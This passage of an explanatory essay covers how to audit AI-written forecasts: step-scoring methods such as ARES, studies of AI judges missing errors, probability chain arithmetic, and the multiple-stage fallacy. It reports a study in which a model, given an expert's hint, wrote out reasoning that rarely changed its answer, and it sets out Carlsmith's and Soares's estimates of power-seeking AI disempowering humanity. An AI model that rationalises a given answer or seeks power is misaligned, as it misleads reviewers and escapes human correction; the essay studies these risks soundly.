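1. Include each premise with the probability that the reviewer gives it. A premise held at 0.9 is in the list in about nine runs out of ten.
2. Ask the entailment model how strongly the included claims support the next step, and record the number.
3. Add that step to the list with a probability equal to the recorded number, and otherwise leave it out.
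4. Repeat for the remaining steps.

After many runs, a step's score is the average of the numbers recorded for it. Written out in full, the quantity that this average estimates is

τₖ = Σ Pr(α) × E(C(α), step k),

where α is one way of including some earlier claims and leaving out others, C(α) is the resulting list, and E is the entailment model. With 5 premises, the tenth step has 14 claims before it and therefore 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible lists, which is why ARES samples them.

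Suppose a memo about the rationing city argues that the reservoir is below a fifth of capacity, so the city will ration water, so it will close its swimming pools. The reviewer holds the premise about the reservoir at 0.9. The entailment model gives rationing 0.8 with that premise in the list and 0.1 without it, so rationing scores

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73.

For the pools, it returns 0.9 if the list includes rationing and 0.2 if it doesn't, whether or not the reservoir claim is there. The closure of the pools then scores

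0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.2 = 0.711.

A naive check, which treats rationing as established and asks whether closing the pools follows, returns 0.9.

The 0.1 measures only how much support the rest of the argument gives to rationing when the reservoir claim is left out. Leaving the claim out is different from supposing it false. Given the premise that the reservoir was full, the entailment model's figure for rationing should be close to zero. The 0.1 is also not the base rate, which was 20% for this city. So the 0.711 is not the probability that the pools will close. A low score shows only that a step lacks support from the argument, and the step may still be likely. In an example from You et al., a story about a woman who puts on her running shoes doesn't entail that she lives in Philadelphia, but she may well live there.

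The number of runs, N, depends on how precise the scores need to be. For one step, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of N independent numbers between 0 and 1 misses its true value by ε or more to 2exp(−2Nε²). For m steps, the chance that at least one score misses is at most m times as large. Setting 2m·exp(−2Nε²) no higher than an acceptable risk δ and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

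For 10 steps, a 5% risk and a tolerance of 0.1, that is ln(400)/0.02, or 300 runs. A chain of 100 steps needs only 415, because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 raises the number for the 10-step chain to 1,199. In practice fewer samples are needed, since many runs produce the same list of claims and can reuse an earlier answer. You et al. needed between 3% and 31% of the theoretical number.

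This bound is the "guarantee" in the paper's title, and it covers only sampling error. With 300 runs, the scores will probably be close to what the same entailment model would give after infinitely many runs. If the entailment model wrongly scores a factory being near capacity as implying that it can't expand, the ARES scores will include that error no matter how many runs are used.

### How well ARES works

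You et al. compared ARES with seven other methods. The table shows results for ARES and the two most natural alternatives, with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model. The score is macro-F1, which averages how well a method identifies correct steps and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect score is 1.

| Test | ARES | One step at a time, taking earlier steps as true | Whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|
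| PRMBench (mathematics with inserted errors) | 0.640 | 0.596 | 0.643 |
| DeltaBench (long AI reasoning) | 0.708 | 0.699 | 0.381 |
| ClaimTrees (made-up rules) | 0.903 | 0.491 | 0.628 |
| CaptainCookRecipes (recipes with a missing ingredient) | 0.633 | 0.428 | 0.530 |

The paper reports that ARES did best on PRMBench, but in its own figures the plain judge scored the same or slightly higher. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the plain judge scored 0.675 on PRMBench and ARES scored 0.636, and ARES came first only on ClaimTrees. On DeltaBench with GPT-4o-mini, ARES was barely better than checking one step at a time.

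ARES's large gains come from ClaimTrees, a dataset in which the researchers removed one rule from each chain and counted every step from that point on as wrong. On chains of 5 steps, ARES scored 0.87 and the whole-chain judge 0.80. On chains of 50, ARES scored 0.89, the judge 0.385, and the best of the other methods about 0.50. But this dataset consists almost entirely of the problem ARES was built to solve. When the researchers inserted errors that no later step used, the whole-chain judge did about as well as ARES. They also note that errors spread less in natural reasoning, and that annotators don't always label the ones that do. So ARES will probably help most with long arguments in which each step depends heavily on the previous one.

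An argument's conclusion can still be true when one of its steps gets a low score for lacking support. In one omelette recipe from the recipe test, the list of ingredients lacked coriander. ARES gave low scores to chopping the coriander, adding it to the bowl and every later step, including beating the eggs and heating the oil. Putting the finished omelette on a plate scored 0.00. These low scores are correct under the test's rules, because each step required the one before, even though a cook could make an omelette without coriander. The whole-chain judge missed the error and gave every step 1.00.

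ARES also needs someone to split the argument into claims first, and it can't detect an error inside a single claim. A human reviewer can use a simpler version without sampling. For each step in the drug log, she crosses out the earlier claims she found unsupported and asks whether the step still follows from the rest. Once she crosses out the sentence about the rivals' capacity, there is no longer any reason to think the stock will last less than six months.

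### Newer judges still struggle to locate errors

The models in the ARES experiments are old, so the gap between whole-chain judging and ARES may now be smaller. The closest newer test of inherited errors is in Chi and Wang's *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026). They put one false step into a correct chain of logic and recomputed everything after it, so the rest stayed consistent with the error. On 100 chains of 7 to 10 steps, Gemini 3.1 classified 94% of the steps correctly and found the first bad step in 82.5% of the chains. GPT-5 scored 87% and 57.5%. With a 13% error rate per step, a model checking ten steps has many chances to flag the wrong one.

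In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) also measured false alarms. They replaced one step in each of 450 correct mathematical solutions with a plausible but illogical one. Three judges who saw the full altered solution reported an error in 88–94% of cases, but identified the altered step in only 56–68%. They also reported errors in 40–55% of the unaltered solutions. When the judges saw only one step and the steps before it, they caught 83–95% of the bad steps and wrongly rejected 10–30% of the good ones. These results are a good reason to ask about one step at a time, even without ARES.

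The same judges were poor at noticing missing steps. After the researchers deleted 70% of the steps in the middle of a solution, the judges still rated its completeness at about 3 out of 4 on average. This matters because a polished memo can leave out the difficult part of an argument and still read smoothly.

In July 2026, Kong, Wu and colleagues tested more recent models on 888 AI-written proofs at university level in *AdvancedMathBench*. GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and rejected 73% of the invalid ones. When it also had to give reasons that matched the experts', its rate for invalid proofs fell to 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had a wrong or incomplete explanation. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. These proofs were harder than average to judge, because the researchers kept those on which repeated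 checks by a smaller model had disagreed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports a similar drop for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0.99 when it only had to judge whether a proof was correct and 0.74 when it had to explain each step.

Kong and colleagues made two choices that a reviewer of forecasts could copy. Their experts marked the whole proof instead of stopping at the first mistake, and they separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction can fix. An early mistake is often harmless, and a reviewer who stops there may miss a fatal one. Kong and colleagues also trained their own checker and accepted a proof only if eight separate passes of the checker all accepted it. This catches errors that most passes miss, but it also rejects more good proofs. Under the majority vote that failed in Hard2Verify, several passes that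 missed an error would have outvoted one that found it.

### How far these results carry over to forecasts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and formal logic, where a step either follows or doesn't. Most steps in a forecast follow only to some degree, and a judge that accepts some gaps has no formal rule for deciding which are too large.

Skill at checking steps transfers weakly even between mathematics and logic. Chi and Wang trained a small model on 20,000 of their logic chains, and its score for finding errors in mathematics rose from 4 to 19 out of 100. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found that how much it helps to show a checker the full reasoning depends heavily on the kind of task. *SCI-PRM* (2026) notes that there is little research on step checking in biomedicine, chemistry and the earth sciences. Forecasts about drug supply or AI progress differ even more from the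 tested material.

The closest test on forecasts is *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), in which an AI judge rated forecasting rationales on five qualities, including whether the reasoning matched the final probability. Human raters scored 170 of the predictions and differed from the judge by less than half a point on average, on a scale with a maximum of 4. This is encouraging for coarse ratings, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by only 0.30 points in how well their reasoning matched their predictions. An average disagreement close to half a point would be larger than that difference. The judge also rated each rationale as a whole, so the ratings don't show which step failed.

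The exact percentages from mathematics therefore shouldn't be used to predict how well a judge will check a drug memo, but the tendency to accept too much probably carries over. Tu's team found this tendency with ordinary factual questions as well as arithmetic, and its likely causes, fluent writing and easily guessed premises, are at least as common in forecasts.

### Did the written steps produce the answer?

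A step can follow from the ones before it and still have had no effect on the memo's final number. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each written step changed a model's answer and tested whether judges could tell this from the text.

They collected solutions by small Qwen3 models to 180 mathematics problems. They cut each solution off at every step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations reached the original answer. A step's importance is the change in that share when the step is added:

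importance = P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing before it).

In one solution, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and nothing changed. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have had trouble telling which of the two sentences affected the answer.

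With 50 continuations on each side, the standard error of such a difference can be as large as 10 percentage points. The researchers therefore looked for jumps that lasted several steps and called a step consequential only if they were 95% sure it changed the chance by more than 10 points. Only about 2% of steps qualified.

Judges were bad at finding the consequential steps. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored about 11–17% of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on solutions with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on solutions with right answers. Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step in wrong solutions was often the one that stated the answer, which is easy to spot.

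The study is limited because the solutions came from small models, the problems were mathematical, and no judge was as capable as the best current judges. Its measure of importance also differs from logical necessity. If a model would work out the same subtotal every time it started again, writing the subtotal down has an importance of zero, even though the argument needs it. So a reviewer can't ignore an error in a step just because the step had little effect on the model.

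One of Du and colleagues' experiments is closer to forecasting. They gave a model moral questions about everyday conflicts, with and without a hint that an expert favoured a certain answer. The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. When given the hint, the model agreed with it 95% of the time and still wrote out its reasoning, but that reasoning rarely changed the answer. A forecasting system that sees a prediction-market price before it starts might likewise justify that price instead of working out an estimate, and readers couldn't tell from the finished text alone whether it had done so.

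Many errors in a model's working also have no effect on its answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which earlier steps each step drew on in 1,260 pieces of AI reasoning. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps never fed into the final answer, usually because the model abandoned that line of thought. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was correct anyway, and 14.4% fed into a wrong one. These figures are approximate because an AI judge labelled the errors. They also describe raw working, where false starts are normal. A finished memo leaves out most false starts, so an error in a memo is more likely to matter.

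These percentages are based on the links in the text, which may not be the links inside the model. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues hid one step at a time from a model and measured how much its predictions for later steps changed. The effects matched the written links little better than a rule that connected each step to the ones just before it.

If the hospital group can run the system that wrote the drug memo, the reviewer can try Du's method on the log. She cuts the log off just before the sentence about the rivals' capacity, lets the system continue many times, and compares the final probabilities with those from runs that start just after the sentence. If both average 6%, writing the sentence made no measurable difference. But the system may have written the same claim again in most of the runs that started before the sentence, so she still needs to rerun the memo with altered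 evidence, such as the made-up article about idle production lines.

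## How much doubt do uncertain steps pass on to the conclusion?

The system that wrote the drug memo got its 6% by multiplying four probabilities. That is the right way to combine a chain of events if each probability assumes the earlier events happened. But the result is only the chance of a shortage happening in the way the memo describes.

### The chain rule

If 1,000 countries were in the memo's situation, a 0.5 chance of a halt would stop the plant in 500 of them. The rivals would be unable to fill the gap in 60% of those 500, which leaves 300. Stocks would run out in half of the 300, and in 40% of those 150 the regulator would not approve imports in time. That leaves 60 countries out of 1,000, or 6%.

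Each percentage applies only to the countries still in the count, so every step after the first has a conditional probability. Since P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), multiplying both sides by P(A) gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the move for C and then D gives the chain rule:

P(A, B, C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

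For the memo, that is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06.

The rule does not assume that the steps are independent, because the conditional probabilities already include any connection between them. But a forecaster can easily get those probabilities wrong. The 0.4, for example, has to be the chance of a late approval when the country's main plant has shut, its other makers cannot help and its stocks have gone. A regulator would probably hurry in that situation, so a figure taken from ordinary import applications would be too high.

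### Other routes to a shortage

A shortage can also happen when the chain does not. The total probability adds up both cases:

P(shortage) = P(chain) + P(no chain) × P(shortage given no chain).

The last term is the other-route probability. Suppose the reviewer finds that, of comparable drugs whose main plant kept running, about one in twenty still ran short within two years, and so uses 0.05. The total is then 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.05 = 0.107, and nearly half of it comes from routes missing from the memo, such as a contaminated ingredient. Even if the regulator were certain to approve imports in time, the chance of a shortage would fall only to 5%.

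Without an estimate for the other routes, the chain shows only that the probability of a shortage is between 6% and 100%. Adding conditions to a chain reduces the lower bound and so widens the range. If a halt that the rivals could not cover were enough to cause a shortage, the lower bound would be 30%. Wallmann and Kleiter's *Degradation in Probability Logic* examines this effect in several forms of argument, where more premises widen the interval for the conclusion.

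### When the argument is valid

Some risk arguments list premises that together guarantee the conclusion, instead of describing a sequence of events. A result associated with the philosopher Ernest Adams applies to these arguments. It defines a claim's uncertainty as one minus its probability, and shows that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties. Ten premises at 0.99 have uncertainties of 0.01 each, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.90. Ten premises at 0.90 have uncertainties that add up to 1, so they don't guarantee the conclusion any probability above zero.

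If an argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one premise is false is never more than the sum of each premise's chance of being false, because the sum counts any overlap more than once.

The conclusion is as uncertain as the bound allows when no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever one of them is. A lottery with one winner meets both conditions. If there are 100 tickets, each premise from "ticket 1 will lose" to "ticket 10 will lose" has a probability of 0.99, and the conclusion "all ten of these tickets will lose" has a probability of exactly 0.90. If there are only ten tickets, each premise has a probability of 0.90, and the conclusion is certainly false because one of the ten must win.

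Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975), point out that in any valid argument that needs all of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties. In most real arguments it is lower. Ten premises at 0.90 give a lower bound of zero for the conclusion's probability, but they are all true about 35% of the time if they are independent, and 90% of the time if they are only ever false together. So a lower bound of zero does not show that the conclusion is unlikely.

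The bound on a conclusion's uncertainty is tighter if the conclusion still follows when a few premises are false. In Adams and Levine's example, a telephone survey reaches 1,000 people and 629 say they are Democrats. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. "Exactly 629 of them are Democrats" depends on all 1,000 answers, whose uncertainties add up to 10, so the bound is useless because no probability can exceed 1. "At least 600 are Democrats" is false only if 30 or more of the 629 answers are wrong. On average 6.29 of them would be wrong, so the chance of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or 21%, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance is less than one in a billion.

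The strength of an argument can depend on whether its sources err independently. Suppose a memo needs 20 facts to be true and has two sources for each, all 95% reliable. If the sources err independently, both are wrong about a given fact 0.25% of the time, and the chance that all 20 facts are true is about 95%. If the two sources for each fact copied the same press release, each fact has a 5% chance of being false. The uncertainties then add up to 1, so there is no guaranteed minimum probability that all 20 facts are true. Adams and Levine call arguments of this kind "deceptively deductive" because they look like pure logic but rely on an assumption about how errors are related.

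The bound also works for a long derivation. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, considers a chain of n steps, each using the previous result and at most m further premises with uncertainty no greater than ε. He also allows for a system whose stated probability at each step is up to δ lower than Adams's bound permits. The uncertainty of the final claim is then at most

u₀ + n(mε + δ),

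where u₀ is the uncertainty of the starting claim. If everything starts at 0.99 and each of five steps uses two further premises, the final claim has a probability of at least 0.89 when δ is zero, and at least 0.84 when δ is 0.01. The worst case therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps.

None of this applies directly to an argument that is strong but not valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the example of inferring from a thousand white swans that all swans are white. The doubt there is about the inference, so a reviewer has to add the inference as an extra premise and include that premise's uncertainty in the sum.

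For a chain of events, multiplying the conditional probabilities gives a better lower bound on the conclusion's probability than adding up the uncertainties. The uncertainties of the memo's four probabilities add up to 2, which would guarantee nothing, but multiplying the probabilities shows that the conclusion is at least 6% likely. With ten links at 0.90 each, it is at least 35% likely. Adams and Levine left conditional claims for later work, but they noted that products of probabilities can replace sums of uncertainties for such claims.

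### Which step matters most

Some of the memo's probabilities are better supported than others, so the reviewer gives each one a range and checks how much the answer changes, which is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose she has read the warning letter and the regulator's file and puts the chance of a halt between 0.4 and 0.6. Only one past case supports the import estimate, so she allows anything from 0.1 to 0.7. Her estimate for the other routes is also rough. The table changes one number at a time.

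| What changes | Range | Chance of the chain | Chance of a shortage by any route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant halts | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.048 to 0.072 | 0.096 to 0.118 |
| Imports are not approved in time | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.015 to 0.105 | 0.064 to 0.150 |
| Other-route probability | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.069 to 0.201 |

The import step affects the product far more than the plant step does, because the top of its range is seven times the bottom, compared with one and a half times for the plant. Changing a step changes the product by the same ratio, so moving a step from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles the product, while moving it from 0.85 to 0.90 raises the product by only 6%. But the other-route probability has the biggest effect on the total, and a reviewer who checked only the memo's own steps would never have varied it.

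The ranges are judgments, and a range that is too narrow can make an important step look unimportant. If the reviewer had only the count of 12 plants, with its 95% interval of 21% to 79%, the plant step would move the product from 0.025 to 0.095, almost as far as the import step does.

Sensitivity analysis is most useful when there is a decision to make. Suppose the hospital group will buy extra stock if the chance of a shortage is above 10%. The estimate of 10.7% is barely above that, and it drops to 10% if the import step is about 0.35 instead of 0.4. So the reviewer should look up how often the regulator was late with emergency imports of other drugs. She should also recheck the other routes, since cutting their probability from 5% to about 4% would reverse the decision too.

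### When one mistake affects several steps

Doubt about a single step doesn't change the average answer. If the import figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7, it averages 0.4 and the product still averages 6%. The average does change when two steps share a source of error.

Suppose two steps each have a probability of either 0.2 or 0.8, and both values are equally likely. If the two probabilities vary independently, their product is equally likely to be 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 or 0.64, which averages 0.25. If they are always equal, the product is either 0.04 or 0.64, which averages 0.34. With four such steps, the average is about 0.06 if the probabilities vary independently and about 0.21 if they are always equal.

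In the drug memo, the estimates for the rivals and for the stocks both depend on whether the rivals have spare capacity. Suppose there is an even chance that they have none. In that case, the chance that they cannot fill the gap is 0.9, and the chance that stocks then run out is 0.8. If they do have some, the chances are 0.3 and 0.2. These average to the memo's 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.30. But the chance of both things happening is

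(0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2) / 2 = 0.39,

and the chain as a whole goes up from 6% to 7.8%.

The chain rule still holds, but the 0.5 is wrong. If the rivals have failed to fill the gap, they probably had no spare capacity, so the chance that stocks run out given that failure is 0.39/0.6, or 0.65. A reviewer can catch this error by asking at each step what she would have learned if all the earlier steps had come true. Skipping this question is one reason a product can come out too low, though how often that happens is part of a wider dispute over multi-stage estimates.

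When one model estimates the probability of every step, its biases are another shared source of error. In the Forecasting Research Institute's simulated strategy games, Lee and colleagues asked 24 models 750 questions whose true chances were spread evenly between 5% and 95%. The true chances averaged 50% but the forecasts averaged 31%, and every model's forecasts were too low on average. A base rate taken from other games averaged 48%, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the gap. For rare events the forecasts were too high, as they were in the city-building game, so no single correction would fix both errors.

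Errors in the same direction compound when estimates are multiplied. If each of four estimates is 20% too low, their product is 59% too low. Having a second model check the first is also less reassuring when all 24 models tend to err in the same direction.

### How well AI systems make conditional forecasts

Good results on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to the conditional probabilities in a chain. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts, but there is much less evidence about how accurate these are. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they partly misunderstood the conditional questions. His account is second-hand and gives no scores or number of questions, so it is little help in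 judging the size of the gap. The experts he spoke to a year later expected steady improvement but still thought AI was worse at conditional questions than the top superforecasters.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score in the real world because the condition often never comes true, and when it does, only one outcome can be observed. The institute avoids this problem by replaying saved games, as it also did for rare events. For the conditional questions, Lee and colleagues used eight games of Freeciv, a strategy game based on *Civilization*, each saved at turn 60.

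Each model read a report on a game at turn 60 and gave the probability of a later event, such as two civilizations agreeing to a cease-fire by turn 120. The researchers then revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, for instance that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked again. The correct answer was how often the event happened in the replays where the fact was true. The test used 400 pairs of question and fact.

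When the new fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, between 86% and 94% of the models' updates were in the right direction. But the models were poor at judging how far to move. Averaged over the models, forecasts shifted by 17 points when the true probability shifted by 7. Overall, their accuracy stayed about the same after updating. Results were worst when the fact and the question concerned the same quantity, such as a loss of cities followed by a question about the number of cities, where updating made 23 of the 24 models less accurate.

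| Forecast, scored after the fact was revealed | Average squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| The models, using the fact | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Base rate from the other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True probability before the fact, ignoring the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error. No model beat the base rate. The bottom row shows that a forecaster who started with the right probability could have ignored the new fact and still done far better than every model. Most of the models' error therefore came from their starting probabilities rather than from how they handled the new fact. This gives reviewers a reason to check a step's probability against a base rate before asking whether the earlier steps should change that probability.

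The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. They again ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and they had not seen the seven other games that the base rate came from. In 174 of the 400 cases, the fact changed the true probability by less than 3 points, so updating could improve the forecast only a little. A system that spends longer on each link would probably do better. Still, a typical miss of 34 points is slightly larger than the 30-point errors in the example above, where a step averaging 0.5 was really 0.2 or 0.8.

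### Forecasting what an action would do

A link in a chain only has to be a conditional probability, but advice about what to do needs a causal one. Suppose the hospital group asks whether holding more stock would make a shortage less likely. If hospitals build up stock because they have heard of trouble at the plant, shortages could be more common among hospitals with large stocks, even though buying stock helps. Researchers write P(Y given do X) for the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, to distinguish it from P(Y given X).

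Alexander describes a way to turn conditional forecasts into a causal one. A forecaster makes a forecast for every combination of the other relevant factors, then compares cases that differ only in the action. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

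Simulations can test causal forecasts because a researcher can change one thing in a saved game. In a pilot in June 2026, Lee and colleagues switched a civilization's government to a republic, or gave it 500 gold, and then continued the game. To check whether conditional wording itself made forecasts worse, they also added an empty condition to the questions. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score hardly changed, at 0.165 with the empty condition and 0.169 without it. With the real change of government, the score was 0.360, worse than always answering 50%. The wording alone doesn't explain that poor score, but the pilot was small and the researchers present it only as a demonstration.

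Their November study used a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. The models received a report on the first 20 days and forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of people were vaccinated on day 21. In the slowest-spreading version, the median number of new infections by day 40 was 1,669 without the vaccine and 388 with half the population vaccinated. Of the 23 models that answered every question, 22 did better than they would have by repeating their no-vaccine forecasts, so their forecasts clearly took the vaccine into account. But on the questions without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook epidemic calculation that used only numbers from the report. When a step in a memo is a matter of arithmetic, as estimating how long a drug stock will last mostly is, the reviewer should do the calculation instead of trusting an estimate.

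The best real-world evidence is more encouraging. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked what effects the researchers would find. The models had no web access, and their training data ended before the results came out. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. GPT-6 Astra, which could be tested on 862 of the questions, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the mean effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

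The models' uncertainty ranges in that study were also fairly well calibrated. Ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained between 75% and 83% for five of the six models. But in Freeciv, ranges meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained only 22% to 77%, depending on the model. A reviewer who needs ranges for a sensitivity analysis therefore can't assume that the ones the system gives are wide enough.

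Vivalt chose studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast, and dropped questions that did not closely match a reported result. The models may also have seen leaked results, although they still beat the simple benchmarks after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best. The larger difference from Freeciv is probably that economists have published many trials of similar programmes, from which a model can learn what size of effect to expect. The memo's import step is based on only one earlier shortage, so the Freeciv results are the safer guide to how far off its estimate of 0.4 might be.

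## Do long chains make a conclusion look too unlikely?

The drug memo's answer of 6% is close to the 6.25% that a system with no information about antibiotics would get by assigning 50% to each of the four steps. With eight steps, the same system would get 0.4%. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but only the first of the memo's four probabilities is based on a count.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against estimates in which a forecaster lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a modest probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Almost any event can be divided into stages, so this method can make almost anything look unlikely, including events that later happen.

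His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver named six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each one. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

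Trump's win alone is weak evidence against the 2% estimate. *Did data journalism lose*, a post on a Princeton election site, calls Silver's theory a wrong path, but says that in July 2015 Trump might have been "just another flash in the pan". The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, though the market prices also reflected seven months of news that Silver did not have.

### Three ways for a product to come out too low

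Yudkowsky blames three separate errors, and each needs a different repair.

One mistake is to treat a stage as required when the outcome can happen without it. The wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump collected so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention, so the "endgame" stage never mattered. The fix is to add the probability of reaching the outcome by other routes. For AI, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example that humans might lose control gradually and permanently without the catastrophe an analyst has specified.

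Another error is to update too little on the earlier stages. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and passes each of six stages with probability 0.9, and an 80% chance that he is weak and passes each with probability 0.4. Before the race, his chance at any one stage is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, as in Silver's list. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. But his chance of passing all six is

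0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 0.11,

because a candidate who gets far is probably strong. After four passes, the chance that he is strong has gone from 20% to 86%, and he has a 72% chance of passing the last two, close to what the markets gave Trump. So a forecaster can be right about every stage taken alone and still get a product seven times too low. Yudkowsky thinks that knowing the rule is not enough, because people update less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one.

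The third error is reluctance to give probabilities near 1. If an event has a 90% chance and someone splits it into ten equally likely steps, each step needs a probability of almost 99%. A forecaster who never goes above 95% will get at most 60% for the event. People who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this error, and a motivated sceptic can always lower the estimate further by adding steps.

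### Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI

The main case in the dispute is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans to achieve objectives, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith split the claim that such systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises.

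Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave his own figures for the same steps in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Good Judgment also asked superforecasters about the steps, and Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Step, supposing the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith | Soares | Superforecasters (median, May 2023) |
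|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
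| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith had already listed all three errors as risks of his method. He called the 5% a lower bound and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit every step. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

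### Soares's objections

Soares thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much too low and that splitting the argument into steps helped produce it. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain at each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's figure falls between the two. There is little evidence, though, that he was reluctant to assign probabilities near 1. He also wrote the argument in three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%, well below 12.5%. But he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep the versions consistent, so their agreement doesn't rule out that reluctance.

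Soares's numbers are a small test of the same charge. He gave the steps in the three-step version probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed in advance that the six-step version would come out lower, and it came to 69%. His estimates for the steps were quick guesses, rounded to the nearest five points, and he was watching for the effect when he made them.

His objection about updating is that if the first few steps come true, some underlying cause probably makes the rest likely too. Carlsmith accepts the principle and suggests possible causes, such as AI abilities rising very fast or societies being generally incompetent in their response. He was also considering raising his figure for the fifth step, because a world with a trillion dollars of damage from rogue AI may already be close to losing control. But he sees no such link between how hard it is to make AI safe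 and how soon powerful AI arrives. The best candidate he offers is that the same pessimistic thinkers might turn out to be right about both.

As an example of another route, Soares mentions systems that someone deploys by accident, even though they don't look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith doubts that such cases make up close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Even if they made up half, the total would only double to about 10%, so this objection can't raise an estimate from 5% to 77%.

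Most of that gap comes from different estimates for the steps, not from the number of steps. In the three-step version, Soares's probability is 1.3 times Carlsmith's that powerful AI arrives, 2.7 times his that safe systems are much harder to build, and 4.75 times his that unsafe ones then cause a catastrophe. These ratios multiply to about 17, which is the whole difference between 4.6% and 77%. A reader trying to decide who is right should therefore focus mostly on whether people would catch and correct misbehaving systems. Soares expects few warnings short of disaster, and points to how little governments changed after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith thinks that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

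### Which side has to explain every step

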